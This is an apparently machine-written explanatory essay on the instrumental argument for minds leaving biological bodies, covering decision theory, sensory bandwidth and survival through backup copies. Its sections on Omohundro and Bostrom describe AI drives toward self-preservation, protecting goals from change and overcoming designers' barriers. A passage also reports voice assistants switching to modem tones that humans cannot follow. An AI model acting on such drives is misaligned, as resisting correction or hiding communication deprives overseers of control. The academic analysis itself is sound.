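# Why a Digital or Augmented Mind Might Want to Leave Its Biological Body: The Instrumental Argument and Its Assumptions

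## The argument and its premises

According to the instrumental argument for self-redesign, an intelligent agent with a human body has a reason to change that body, and perhaps to give up biology altogether, even if it has nothing against being human. Such an agent sees a narrow band of light, thinks with slow cells and dies within about a century. Whatever its goals, it would probably accomplish more with better senses, more time and a faster mind. The argument grew out of transhumanism, a movement that favours using technology to go beyond the limits of human biology, and out of later work on the motives of advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

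An astronomer might want to understand how the first galaxies formed. Much of the evidence reaches Earth as infrared light, which she cannot see. She can hold only a few ideas in mind at once, and she will probably die before she has fully answered the question. Infrared vision, a larger working memory and another thousand years of life would all help her answer it. A composer or the founder of a famine charity could reason the same way about quite different goals.

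### Basic terms

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something the agent wants because it helps achieve a final goal. When a man saves for a plane ticket to see his daughter, the visit is his final goal and the ticket is an instrumental one. If she flew to him instead, he would no longer want the ticket. Money helps with so many different final goals that nearly everyone wants some, which makes it a *convergent instrumental goal*. According to the instrumental argument, a better body is also a convergent instrumental goal.

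A mind's *substrate* is the physical material it runs on, such as neurons or computer chips. The same song can be stored on a vinyl record or a phone, but philosophers dispute whether a mind can move between materials in a similar way. Even if it can, it would still run on something physical. Eric Watt Forste (1997), in *Re: Upload motivations*, a message to a transhumanist mailing list, complained that people kept treating the move as an escape from the physical world, when it only swaps an old body for a new one.

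An *upload* is a mind run on a computer that imitates how a particular person's brain works. Similarly, a laptop can run an old console game by using a program that imitates the console's chips. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) describes three steps for creating an upload. Technicians would scan a brain in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons from the scan, adding models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the whole structure on a powerful computer. The resulting mind could control a robot body or live in a virtual world. This technique, called brain emulation, remains hypothetical for human brains.

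### The seven premises

Spelled out in full, the argument has seven premises:

1. The agent has goals that reach beyond what it can already do.
2. A human body limits the agent's perception, lifespan and thinking.
3. An available redesign would loosen those limits.
4. What the agent values in its own existence would survive the change.
5. Nothing the agent values for its own sake depends on keeping the body.
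6. The agent's goals would survive the change.
7. The gain exceeds the costs and beats every alternative.

Premises 1 to 3 establish that the agent has something to gain. Premise 1 is true of the astronomer, but not of someone who only wants to finish a crossword this afternoon. Premise 2 is the least controversial of the seven, though how much each limit matters depends on the goal. Premise 3 is harder to satisfy than it looks, because the redesign has to address the limit that holds the agent back. In *After Life*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1989) used this point against two milder proposals. Genetic engineers might give people better brains and hardier metabolisms, but the brains would still consist of neurons, which switch less than a thousand times a second. Surgeons might put a human brain into a robot body, which would remove most physical limits but leave the person no more intelligent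 than before.

Premises 4 to 6 concern whether the gain would be worth having for the agent who chooses. If the astronomer wants to see the early galaxies herself, she gains nothing if the upload that sees them is someone else. Bostrom reports that transhumanists disagree about whether the original person would survive uploading. If she only wants someone to find the answer, premise 4 matters much less, because a successor could find it.

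Premise 5 fails for a person who loves dancing or eating and could not really do either in another form. Szabo (1993), in *Uploading, Self-Transformation & Sexual Engineering*, also raised the worry that suddenly losing hormones and organs might disorient even someone with mainly intellectual interests. As for premise 6, an agent that came out of the change with new goals would stop working for its old ones. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, expects many AI systems to decline available upgrades for this reason.

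Premise 7 is a comparison, and a small piece of notation makes it exact. Let *U(x)* stand for how fully the agent expects to achieve its goals if it takes option *x*, with all costs and risks already counted. The *net instrumental value* of redesign is then

*N* = *U*(redesign) − *U*(best alternative)

and premise 7 is true when *N* is greater than zero. Suppose the astronomer expects to get 50 percent of the way to her goal as she is. A successful redesign would take her to 80 percent, but there is one chance in ten that the operation kills her and she gets nowhere. Her expected score with redesign is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0 = 72, well above 50. Now suppose that she could instead join the team of a new infrared telescope, and that this would take her to 75 percent. *N* is then 72 − 75 = −3, and she should keep her eyes and join the team.

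So a redesign can be a large improvement on the present body and still be a worse choice than using a tool, working with a collaborator, or waiting ten years for a safer operation. Bostrom (2012) similarly argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need to be intelligent itself.

### The agents in question

Writers have applied the argument to agents in very different positions, and the premises are not equally plausible for all of them.

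An *augmented human* has devices or biological changes that extend the senses, body or thinking, while the brain stays biological. Each change can be small, and the person can often try it before going further, so premises 4 and 6 seem fairly safe to assume. But the gain is smaller, because any limits that come from neurons remain.

A *person considering uploading* could gain more and lose more. In Moravec's version, a robot surgeon copies the brain layer by layer and removes the tissue as it goes, so there is no old brain to return to. In this case the argument depends mostly on premise 4, and premise 5 has to hold for someone who has had bodily wants all their life.

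An *upload that still has a human-like design* has already changed substrate. Its remaining limits come from what its makers copied, such as simulated eyes that respond only to visible light, or a running speed that matches the old brain. The economist Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* describes uploads as something engineers could make with little understanding of how a brain works. There is good reason to expect early uploads to have these limits, because such engineers would have to copy the human design much as they found it. Bostrom expects an accurate upload to inherit the original person's motives, but he warns that the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them, so Premise 5 is still in question. Redesign is less risky for an upload than for the person on the operating table, because an upload can store a backup before it edits itself.

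The remaining case is an *AI whose makers confine it to a human-like body*. Such an AI may never have had human wants. Bostrom notes that an artificial mind need not care about food, injury or reproduction for their own sake, and if it does not, premise 5 is easy to satisfy. The best-known popular version of the argument involves this kind of AI. In a 2009 episode of the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, which Scarlato discusses in *No Exit* (2009), the robot John Cavil complains that his human body keeps him from seeing gamma rays and hearing X-rays.

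### Four conclusions

If all seven premises are true of an agent, redesign is its best option by its own standards. People who discuss the argument tend to slide from there to larger claims. It helps to keep four conclusions apart:

- **Reason:** the agent has a reason to redesign itself.
- **Action:** the agent will redesign itself.
- **Strength:** the agent will pursue redesign strongly, ahead of most other things it could do.
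- **Convergence:** agents with very different goals will do the same.

Only the claim about reason follows from the premises. An agent can have *some* reason to redesign itself even when a premise fails. The astronomer in the telescope example has such a reason, but her other option is better. The claim about action also assumes that the agent recognises its reason and acts on it. Many people, for example, have excellent reasons to exercise but do not. Bostrom argues that a more intelligent agent is more likely to see its true instrumental reasons, which makes the inference from reason to action more secure for a very capable AI than for a person.

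Strength depends on how large *N* is, and the premises establish only that it is above zero. Convergence depends on whether the premises, particularly 1, 5 and 7, hold across a wide range of goals. Neither implies the other. Almost everyone with an email account has some reason to delete old messages, but for most people it is a weak one. Someone determined to win a singing contest has a strong reason to take lessons, which few other people share.

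### History of the argument

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane and the scientist J. D. Bernal were speculating about redesigned human beings in the 1920s, and Bernal's 1929 book included bionic implants. Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), from which he adapted *After Life*, gave the argument much of its present form. Moravec expected people to live much longer and machines to become much more intelligent than people. He thought a long life would lose much of its point if humans had to spend it listening to machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. He rejected genetic engineering and brain transplants for the reasons above, and concluded that the mind itself would have to move to a computer. He also expected the mind to keep redesigning itself after the move. A mind running a thousand times faster might find ordinary life unbearably dull, so one of its first edits would be to delay the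 onset of boredom. It would then need more memory for the longer trains of thought that followed.

During the 1990s the discussion moved to the mailing list of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation that Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1992. Bostrom recalls that many people first met transhumanist ideas there. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* lists *Mind Children* among ten basic books. In January 1997, under the heading *Upload motivations* (1997), a list member ranked motives for uploading, with longevity first, self-improvement second, and others such as scarcity and curiosity after them in no fixed order. Forste replied that he was fond of his body and that its main faults were that it aged and could not function in most of the physical universe.

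The fullest Extropian statement of the wish is *A Letter to Mother Nature* (More 2009), which More first read at a conference in 1999. It proposes seven amendments to the human constitution, including an end to ageing, senses better than those of any other creature, a larger working memory and a refusal to remain purely biological. One amendment, which would reshape human motives and emotions, fits poorly with the instrumental argument. Someone who wants that change does not want premise 6 to be true without exception. The Extropians wanted, in part, to become a different kind of person for its own sake.

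A few years later, the inventor Ray Kurzweil restated the case in terms of computing in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He granted that the brain recognises patterns well because about a hundred trillion connections work at once, but said that each basic neural operation is several million times slower than one in an electronic circuit, and that the body is frail and takes a lot of work to maintain. He predicted that technology would let people live for as long as they wanted.

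All of these authors were writing about what human beings want or ought to want. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro turned the idea into a prediction about goal-seeking systems in general. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, identified several "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present in a sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers counteract them. Such a system would tend to:

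- study its own workings and improve itself;
- clarify its goals and act rationally on them;
- protect those goals from change;
- protect itself from harm;
- acquire resources and use them efficiently.

Omohundro's reasoning about self-improvement depends on the fact that when a system changes its own software or hardware, the change affects everything it does from then on. In the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) explains that a better algorithm therefore benefits the system for its whole future, while an accidental change of goals does damage for just as long. He concludes that a system would examine itself closely before changing anything.

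The argument for clear, consistent goals is similar. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles for ever, using time and energy without improving its position. Omohundro argues that a self-improving system would avoid such losses by coming to act as if it had a *utility function*, a rule that gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. In an earlier paper, Omohundro (2007) derived a drive towards efficiency that extends beyond software to atomically precise physical structures, which comes close to a general claim about substrate.

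Omohundro defended all four conclusions for advanced AI. He expected nearly every such system, whatever its goal, to improve itself and to try to overcome any barrier its designers put in the way.

Bostrom's version is more guarded. His *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge. People do not normally feel a drive to file their tax returns, he observed, yet most have a good instrumental reason to do so. He named five categories of convergent goal:

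1. Self-preservation: an agent that still exists can go on working for its goals.
2. Goal-content integrity: an agent that keeps its present final goals is more likely to achieve them.
3. Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning leads to better decisions.
4. Technological perfection: better technology gets more of what the agent wants out of the same materials.
5. Resource acquisition: matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any project.

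Because Bostrom's list does not include a new body or substrate, the case for redesign has to combine several of its categories, chiefly self-preservation, cognitive enhancement and technological perfection. Another category, goal-content integrity, counts against any change that might alter what the agent wants. Bostrom also attached conditions to each category. Enhancement has drawbacks, for instance, and its value is clearly enormous only in special situations, such as that of an agent with nearly unlimited goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence. His thesis therefore gives firmer support to the claim that many agents would have a reason to pursue these goals than to the claim that the reason would be strong. He extended the reasoning behind cognitive enhancement to information, which agents would value because it also improves their decisions. An agent with human eyes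 and ears might want better ones for the same reason.

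## Better senses and the value of information

Decision theorists can measure how much an agent's decisions would improve with better senses. They use the *value of information*, which is how much better the agent expects to do by deciding with a piece of information than without it, assuming it makes the best choice it can either way.

Suppose the astronomer has one night on a large telescope and must choose between two faint smudges in the sky. One is an early galaxy and the other is a nearby cloud of dust, and she has no idea which is which. Spending the night on the galaxy is worth 100 to her, and spending it on the dust is worth nothing. If she guesses, her expected value is 50. If she had infrared eyes that picked out the galaxy 90 percent of the time, and she trusted them, her expected value would be 90. The information is therefore worth 90 − 50 = 40.

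### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal agent

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a note proving that this value is never negative, provided that the information is free and the agent is an ideal decision-maker. He was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, as Torsell explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024). Ayer was criticising a theory on which a probability estimate is correct relative to the evidence it uses. A gambler, for example, can estimate a horse's chances from the fact that a champion jockey will ride it, or from everything she knows about the race. If both estimates are correct, it is unclear why she should prefer to base her bet on the one that uses more evidence.

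Good's answer was that she can expect to do better that way. He compared acting at once with making an observation first. Write *P(r)* for the probability that the observation has result *r*, and *U(a, r)* for the expected value of act *a* given that result. With Σ adding up over all the possible results, the two policies are worth:

Acting at once: max over *a* of Σ *P(r)* × *U(a, r)*

Looking first: Σ *P(r)* × max over *a* of *U(a, r)*

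An agent that acts at once must choose one act and accept its average value across the possible results of looking. An agent that looks first can choose the best act for each result, so its average value is always at least as high. The astronomer's infrared eyes can give two results, "left" and "right", each with probability 0.5. If she commits to the left smudge in advance, she expects 90 when the result would have been "left" and 10 when it would have been "right", for an average of 50. If she looks first, she can choose the smudge that matches the result, and she expects 90 in both cases.

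She can ignore the result after looking, so she cannot expect to lose by looking first. She expects to gain unless the same act is best whatever she sees. Others had reached versions of this theorem before Good. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proved one in an unpublished note, which Brian Skyrms found in a Cambridge archive in 1986. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved the result independently in 1954. Good's proof matters to the instrumental argument because it does not depend on what the agent wants, so *U* can measure galaxies observed or symphonies finished.

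### Comparing one sense with another

Good compared having some information with having none. An agent considering new eyes already has a pair, so it needs to know when one source of information is better than another. In 1951, the statistician David Blackwell called one experiment more informative than another if, whatever actions are available, a person using it can achieve every pattern of expected losses that a person using the other can. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that, in terms of gains, every decision-maker who reasons by probability can expect to do at least as well with the more informative source.

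Blackwell's theorem connects this practical ranking to a purely statistical relation called garbling. Garbling a source means scrambling its readings at random, without looking at the world again. A smudged photocopy, for example, is a garbling of the original page. According to the theorem, source A is at least as useful as source B for every possible decision exactly when B is a garbling of A.

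Suppose the observatory owns an infrared camera that picks out the galaxy 85 percent of the time, and that neither the camera's accuracy nor that of the infrared eyes depends on which smudge is the galaxy. If someone reversed one in sixteen of the eyes' readings at random, the results would be right 0.9 × 15/16 + 0.1 × 1/16 = 85 percent of the time. The camera's readings are therefore statistically equivalent to a garbled version of the eyes' readings. If both were free, nobody would have a reason to prefer the camera's readings for this choice or any other that depends on which smudge is the galaxy.

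Blackwell's theorem is the strongest formal support for a convergent wish for better senses. Bostrom argues for his convergent goals by describing how each would help in typical situations, whereas the theorem covers every goal at once. An agent that adds infrared vision to its ordinary sight can always disregard the infrared, so its old senses are a garbling of its new ones, and it cannot expect to do worse. The same reasoning does not support replacing one sense with another. Infrared-only eyes and ordinary eyes each detect light that the other misses, so neither is a garbling of the other, and the better choice depends on the goal.

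"At least as useful" can also mean no gain at all. Infrared vision would do almost nothing for a chess player. Even a good instrument could be worthless to the astronomer. If she already had the 90 percent eyes and also borrowed the 85 percent camera, she should still follow her eyes whenever the two disagreed, so the camera would never change her choice. The theorems therefore support only a weak form of convergence. Almost any ideal agent would accept better senses if they were free, but how much it would give up to get them depends on the decisions it faces.

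### When an agent is better off not knowing

Information usually takes time and effort to acquire, or extra storage and processing, and Bostrom points out that an agent may prefer to know less for these reasons. He gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain. An agent with new eyes would have to keep processing what it saw for as long as it had them, and this would be a waste of resources if the new information never affected its decisions.

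Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the common view that every apparent exception to Good's theorem involves a hidden downside of this kind. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Schwarz doubts that the proof can be defended so easily. In one of his cases, not knowing something is part of the final goal. You would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography, but only if you don't know who the villain is. Someone offers you a free plot summary before you choose between the books. If you read it, you will end up with the biography, so you should turn it down. Good's proof assumes that learning a fact doesn't change how good each option is, but here learning who the villain is spoils the novel's suspense.

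Schwarz also describes a case in which other people can foresee what you will find out. A reliable predictor has put money in one of two boxes. If she predicted that you would look out of the window to check for rain, she put $1 in the black box. If she predicted that you would not look, she put $2 in the white box. You think the two predictions are equally likely, so without looking you should take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you look, you will be confident that she predicted it and will take the black box. By your estimate before looking, that choice is worth only 50 cents on average, so you should not look, even though looking carries no penalty and the weather doesn't affect the payoff. This reasoning assumes causal decision theory, under which an agent considers only what its choice can cause.

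The problem extends beyond predictors like this, which few people deal with. Bostrom notes that the standard model assumes agents are not transparent to one another. A hostage may be safer if she never sees her kidnapper's face, because a kidnapper who knows she could identify him has a reason to kill her. An upload or AI whose memory others can inspect would be in this position far more often than a human is.

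Good's theorem also requires precise beliefs. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that it does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as an agent who can say only that a chance lies between 20 and 60 percent. An agent may well have such beliefs about a sense that nobody has tried. The proof also assumes that the agent will revise its beliefs correctly, which is less certain if a new sense disrupts the concepts it thinks with. Most of these gaps arise only in particular circumstances, but an agent choosing new senses will always have to consider the resources they require.

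### Instruments instead of new eyes

The main objection to treating better senses as a reason to change one's body is that instruments can supply the information without surgery. Astronomers already observe in infrared, for example, because their telescopes turn the radiation into visible pictures. Other instruments do the same for X-rays, ultrasound and radio waves. An instrument's owner can also switch it off or replace it, and several people can share it.

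The infrared eyes are worth 40 to the astronomer if she has no instrument. If she can use the 85 percent camera, she can already expect 85, so the eyes add only 5. If the operation might kill her, as before, she should accept a risk of death of up to about 44 percent without the camera, since 0.56 × 90 is roughly 50. With the camera, she should accept at most about 5.6 percent.

Defenders of the instrumental argument can reply that data on a screen still has to pass through human eyes into a human brain. A modern telescope collects far more data than anyone can look at, so the limit would be how fast a brain can take in data and use it. External instruments would not remove that limit, but measurements of human performance suggest that new eyes would not remove it either.

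### Ten bits per second

The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister base their estimate on how many different outcomes a person could have produced in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task.

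An advanced typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the rate is about 10 bits per second. How hard the typist hits the keys doesn't count because it doesn't change the text. Expert typists rely on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when typing random letters. Most people type well below the expert rate. The New York Times (2024) cites a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers who averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second.

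Slow fingers might explain the typing figure, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded. One record-holder inspected his cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. Solving the cube took him only slightly longer than inspecting it, which suggests that his hands were not the bottleneck. In another contest, a memory champion studied a shuffled pack of cards for 12.74 seconds and later recalled its order, a rate of about 18 bits per second. The record for memorising binary digits is about 5 bits per second.

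The senses are much faster. Zheng and Meister calculate that the six million cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and the optic nerve up to about 100 million. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a lower estimate of about 10 million for the human retina, which other researchers scaled up from guinea pig recordings. By any of these estimates, the eye already delivers at least a million times more information than a person acts on.

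People find this hard to believe because a glance seems to reveal a whole scene in sharp detail. Zheng and Meister call that impression an illusion. We find detail wherever we point our eyes, so we assume we were seeing all of it at once. The brain also appears to handle decisions one at a time. At a party, for example, a listener can follow one conversation but not ten, although the sound of all ten reaches her ears.

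The figure of 10 bits per second is only approximate. The estimates Zheng and Meister collected include 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 39 for speech across 17 languages and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. The more serious criticism, made in a published comment by the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, is that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei told The New York Times that the rate would be vastly higher if signals for standing, walking and recovering from a trip were included, but he thought the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

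That concession matters more for the instrumental argument than the criticism does. A gymnast might gain from faster unconscious signals, but the astronomer has to interpret her data deliberately. If her limit is how fast she can do that, infrared eyes would only add to sensory data that her brain already mostly discards. A redesign that improved only her senses would leave that limit in place, so Premise 3 would fail for it.

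A new sense could still be useful to her, because the value of information depends on which bits arrive as well as how many. Her choice between the two smudges requires only a single bit, which even a slow brain can absorb in a moment, and that bit can be worth 40 out of 100. A carbon monoxide alarm transmits hardly more than one bit and can save a household. The estimate does rule out the idea that a person with ten times the sensory data would make decisions ten times as well. It also strengthens the case for instruments, because an alarm or a computer can sift the data first and pass on only the few bits that matter.

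### Adding senses to a human brain

Sensory substitution experiments show that the brain can learn to use new kinds of signal, at least when they come through an existing channel. Xie and Alanwar describe a study in which blind people learned to see, without having their eyes rebuilt, through a camera that projected its image onto the skin of their backs. An old estimate puts the capacity of touch at about a million bits per second, which is a tenth of the figure for vision but far more than anyone can consciously use. The skin therefore has room to carry additional information.

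Researchers in Osnabrück developed the feelSpace belt, which gives wearers a sense that people do not ordinarily have. The belt holds a ring of small vibrators around the waist, and the one facing north buzzes, so wearers can feel which way they are facing. A ring of sixteen vibrators could signal at most four bits at a time. That can be enough, because walkers seldom need to know more than roughly where north is.

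To benefit from an added sense, the brain also has to give it the right weight. Xie and Alanwar review evidence that people combine vision and touch almost ideally, relying more on touch when an experimenter makes the picture noisy. The astronomer should follow the same rule when her eyes and her camera disagree. But people who see one flash while hearing two beeps tend to see two flashes. An ideal agent could disregard the beeps, but a human has less control over whether they affect what she sees, so Good's guarantee does not fully apply to a sense wired into a human brain.

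Implants could in principle bypass the eyes and skin. The biologist Levin, in *The Space Of Possible Minds*, expects engineered devices in the brain to give people novel senses within a decade or two. So far, the best-documented data rates are for getting information out of the brain. Zheng and Meister cite one implant that decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another that decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits per second by the method they used for typing. These rates can transform the life of someone who cannot move or speak, but they are no improvement on healthy hands. Interfaces that need no surgery are slower still. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026), people using one such device managed 0.32 to 0.47 bits per second, compared with 4.78 to 6.37 with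 a mouse.

Researchers disagree about whether better implants could go much further. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit on conscious thought. Even Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, thinks more sensory input is unlikely to make people think faster.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is a little more open to the possibility of a faster hidden stream of plans or meanings, because all the existing estimates come from people using natural bodies. But he warns against confusing the number of electrodes with the amount of information a person can use. An implant may record an enormous quantity of neural activity, but a computer can decode only some of it, and the person means to express only some of what is decoded. He also argues that stimulation might speed up learning,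 but no one could install the skill of riding a bicycle like a file, because it depends on the rider's own muscles, balance and practice. He expects better implants to bring real gains early on, followed by strongly diminishing returns.

The case for giving an augmented human new senses is modest, because instruments can provide most of the information and the brain would still process it as slowly as before. An upload that copied the brain faithfully would have the same bottleneck, though it might run faster.

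An AI in a human-like body could be in a quite different position. Zheng and Meister mention that programs playing the video game *StarCraft* against people have to be slowed down to a human rate of action. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice assistants each confirmed that the other was an AI, then switched from English to modem-like tones that no human listener could follow. If an AI can process far more than human eyes and ears deliver, its senses limit it, and better ones could be very useful. It still might not need a new body, since a radio link to a distant telescope would serve it about as well as a telescope in its head. Cavil's complaint about gamma rays is strongest if his makers gave him no such link, so that he would have to read the detector's screen with human eyes.

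## Longer life and the completion of goals

Even with better eyes, the astronomer would have perhaps fifty years left to work on a question that may take centuries to answer. Bostrom counts self-preservation among his convergent goals because an agent like her, whose goal lies partly in the future, has an instrumental reason to still exist then.

Bostrom thinks people usually also value survival for its own sake, as a final goal, whereas engineers could build an AI that placed no final value on it. That AI would still have an instrumental reason to survive. An agent loses this instrumental reason when someone else can do its work, but any final desire to live remains. Suppose the founder of the famine charity learned for certain that famine would end on the same date whether she lived or died. She would presumably still want to live, even without her charitable reason, but an AI that cared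 only about famine would have no reason to stay alive.

The value of survival as a means, then, is how much further the goal will get if the agent lives rather than dies. Suppose the astronomer only wants someone to find the answer. If the project would get 80 percent of the way with her help and 70 percent without it, her survival adds 10 percentage points.

### How the risk of death rises with age

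The yearly risk of death is lowest in childhood and climbs steeply through adult life. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives the chance that an American of each age will die within the year. The last column below shows how long people would live on average if their risk stayed permanently at its level for that age.

| Age | Chance of dying within a year | Average years left | Average years left if the risk stopped rising |
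|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 69.5 | about 10,000 |
| 26 | 0.1% | 54.0 | about 1,000 |
| 40 | 0.22% | 41.0 | about 460 |
| 60 | 0.88% | 23.6 | about 110 |
| 80 | 4.6% | 9.4 | about 21 |
| 90 | 13.8% | 4.6 | about 7 |

In 1825 the English actuary Benjamin Gompertz proposed that the risk of death grows exponentially with age. William Makeham later added a constant for dangers that threaten people of all ages, such as accidents. Together they give

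*h(x)* = *c* + *a* × *e*^(*bx*)

where *h(x)* is the risk at age *x*, *c* is Makeham's constant, *a* sets the level of the part that rises and *b* sets how fast it rises. In the American table the risk grows about 63-fold between the ages of 40 and 90. That is six doublings in fifty years, or one every eight years or so. The formula does not fit infancy, when the risk is falling, and researchers disagree about whether the climb slows down among the very old.

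Suppose an agent did not age and its risk of death stayed at 0.1 percent a year, roughly that of a 26-year-old American. Its chance of surviving *t* years would be 0.999 to the power *t*, which is about 37 percent for 1,000 years and about 0.005 percent, or one in 22,000, for 10,000 years. A body ten times as safe would raise the chance of surviving 10,000 years to 37 percent. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) point out in *Indefinite survival through backup copies* that any fixed risk, however small, makes death certain in the long run.

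### Copies and repair

An upload could do much better by keeping a second copy of itself. Suppose it has two copies in different cities, each with a 0.1 percent risk of destruction a year, and that nothing which harms one affects the other. When one is lost, technicians replace it from the survivor within a month. The upload comes to an end only if one copy fails and the other fails during the month before the replacement is ready. The yearly chance of that is

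2 × 0.001 × (0.001 ÷ 12) = 1 in 6 million

and the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 99.8 percent. Whether a restored copy would be the same person is a separate question, but the copy would go on working for the same goal.

Most of this improvement comes from replacing lost copies. Without replacement, the chance that at least one of the two lasts 10,000 years would be only 0.009 percent, about double the chance for a single body. To match the pair with replacement, a single body would have to be 6,000 times as safe as the one we started with.

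Sandberg and Armstrong calculate the risk for any number of copies. If each of *N* copies has a chance *µ* of being destroyed in a given period, and survivors replace all the losses before the next period begins, the chance of losing every copy in the same period is *µ* to the power *N*. If the number of copies is fixed, this risk stays the same each period, so all the copies will eventually be lost. But they prove that an agent can have a real chance of lasting forever if the number of copies keeps growing, even very slowly. If each copy had a 0.1 percent risk of destruction a year, adding one copy every time the upload's age grew tenfold would be enough.

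All these figures depend on the copies failing independently. Suppose that something such as a war, a faulty software update or an intruder with access to both sites destroys both copies at once, on average once in 10,000 years. That risk is 600 times as large as the risk of two separate accidents, and it lowers the chance of lasting 10,000 years from 99.8 percent to about 37 percent. A third copy exposed to the same events would barely help.

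Sandberg and Armstrong expect shared causes of this kind to account for most of the risk in practice. All the copies might orbit the same unstable star, or a large store of them might attract terrorists. The repair system is also a shared cause, because it might fail to notice a loss or install a broken replacement. They suggest using several independent repair systems that can check on one another. Past a certain number of copies, though, the remaining shared dangers outweigh the tiny risk of separate accidents, and adding more copies brings no benefit.

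An agent that wants to last should therefore put its effort into repair, and into keeping its copies far apart and on different equipment, before it tries to make its body tougher. Such an agent would have little reason to care about any particular body. Bostrom argues that for software agents, which can easily switch bodies or duplicate themselves, preserving one particular implementation need not matter much as a means to their goals.

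The ability to back up software supports the argument for leaving biology, since nobody can back up a living brain, and an augmented human would still have only one. It gives less support to the idea that an artificial agent would want a *better* body. If an AI's makers keep a copy of its software and would reinstall it after an accident, the AI already has most of the protection it needs, even in a human-like body.

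### When survival adds little

Premise 1 is weakest for an agent that will soon achieve its goals. Someone who wants only to see one granddaughter graduate, for example, may need just ten more years. Bostrom complicates this with an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking the count, because each check would make it slightly more certain that it had succeeded. It would have some reason to continue existing as long as checking took no resources and carried no risk. But each check is worth less than the last, so that reason would soon become too weak to justify using significant resources or facing serious danger.

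An agent may also care less about what happens later, and moderate impatience is enough to remove nearly all the appeal of living another thousand years instead of 60. If it gives each year 5 percent less weight than the year before, the next 60 years contain about 95 percent of all the value it could ever get from a steady stream of results. If the weight falls by only 0.1 percent a year, those 60 years contain about 6 percent.

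However, discounting does not make an agent neglect itself. In discussing space colonisation, Bostrom observes that discounting reduces the weight of future burdens as well as future gains. An impatient upload would still make repairs when they were needed, if they were worthwhile at that time. Discounting most strongly discourages a redesign, such as a risky operation, whose burdens or dangers come now and whose benefits come centuries later.

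The remaining case is a goal that others can carry on. Scientists train students, and the founder of a charity can write its constitution and choose good trustees. Human successors drift away from a founder's aims, which gives the founder some reason to stay alive, but machines might be more faithful. According to *AGI and lock-in*, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) would make it feasible to record detailed values precisely and to build institutions that competently pursued them for millions of years. A founder with such an institution would have much less need to survive. Bostrom suggests that when software agents can swap memories and skills, it may make more sense to track them by their goals than by their bodies or personalities. For an agent that thinks of itself this way, having a faithful successor is close to surviving.

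Successors cannot help an agent that wants to see the outcome in person. Scientific American's *Would You Live Forever (If You Could)?* describes a journalist asking a married couple at a wedding reception whether they would upload their brains. The husband, a 42-year-old medical researcher, said yes at once. He expected his research to produce results over several centuries and wanted to see them, and he was curious about the world 10,000 years from now. Other researchers could finish his work, but he would have to be alive to see the results himself. His wife refused. She regarded death as part of life and wanted to know what dying was like, which she could never learn if she lived forever.

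### Williams and Fischer on endless life

The husband assumed he would still be curious after 10,000 years. The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought no human being could stay interested forever. His essay "The Makropulos Case" discusses a play by Karel Čapek in which an elixir keeps Elina Makropulos at a biological age of 37 for 300 years. By then her life has become dull and empty, so she refuses another dose and dies. Williams believed her decision was rational and that anyone who lived long enough would end up in her position.

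Pereira and Timmerman (2020) set out his reasoning in *The (un)desirability of immortality*. The reasoning starts from a distinction between two kinds of desire. A *conditional desire* depends on being alive already. People want water because they need it to live, so wanting water gives them no reason to go on living. A *categorical desire*, such as wanting to finish a novel or watch one's children grow up, does give them such a reason.

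Williams argued that, with enough time, a person will either satisfy or lose interest in each of her categorical desires. Unless she has developed new ones, she will then be unbearably bored and have nothing to live for. If her desires are entirely new, she will have become so different that her present self has no reason to want that life. In both cases, she has no reason *now* to go on living past some date.

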